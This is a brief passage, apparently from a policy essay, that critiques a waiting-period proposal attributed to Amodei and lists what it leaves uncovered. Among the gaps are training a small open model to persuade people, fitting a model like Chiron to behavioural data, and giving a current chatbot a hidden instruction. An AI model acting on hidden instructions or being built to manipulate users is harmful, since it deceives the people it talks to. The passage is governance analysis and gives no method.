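Amodei's waiting period would likewise restrict the use of new models to build better ones, but a company could still use the new models on its customers. It also wouldn't cover existing models, so someone could still train a small open model to persuade, fit a model like Chiron to new behavioural data, or give a current chatbot a hidden instruction.
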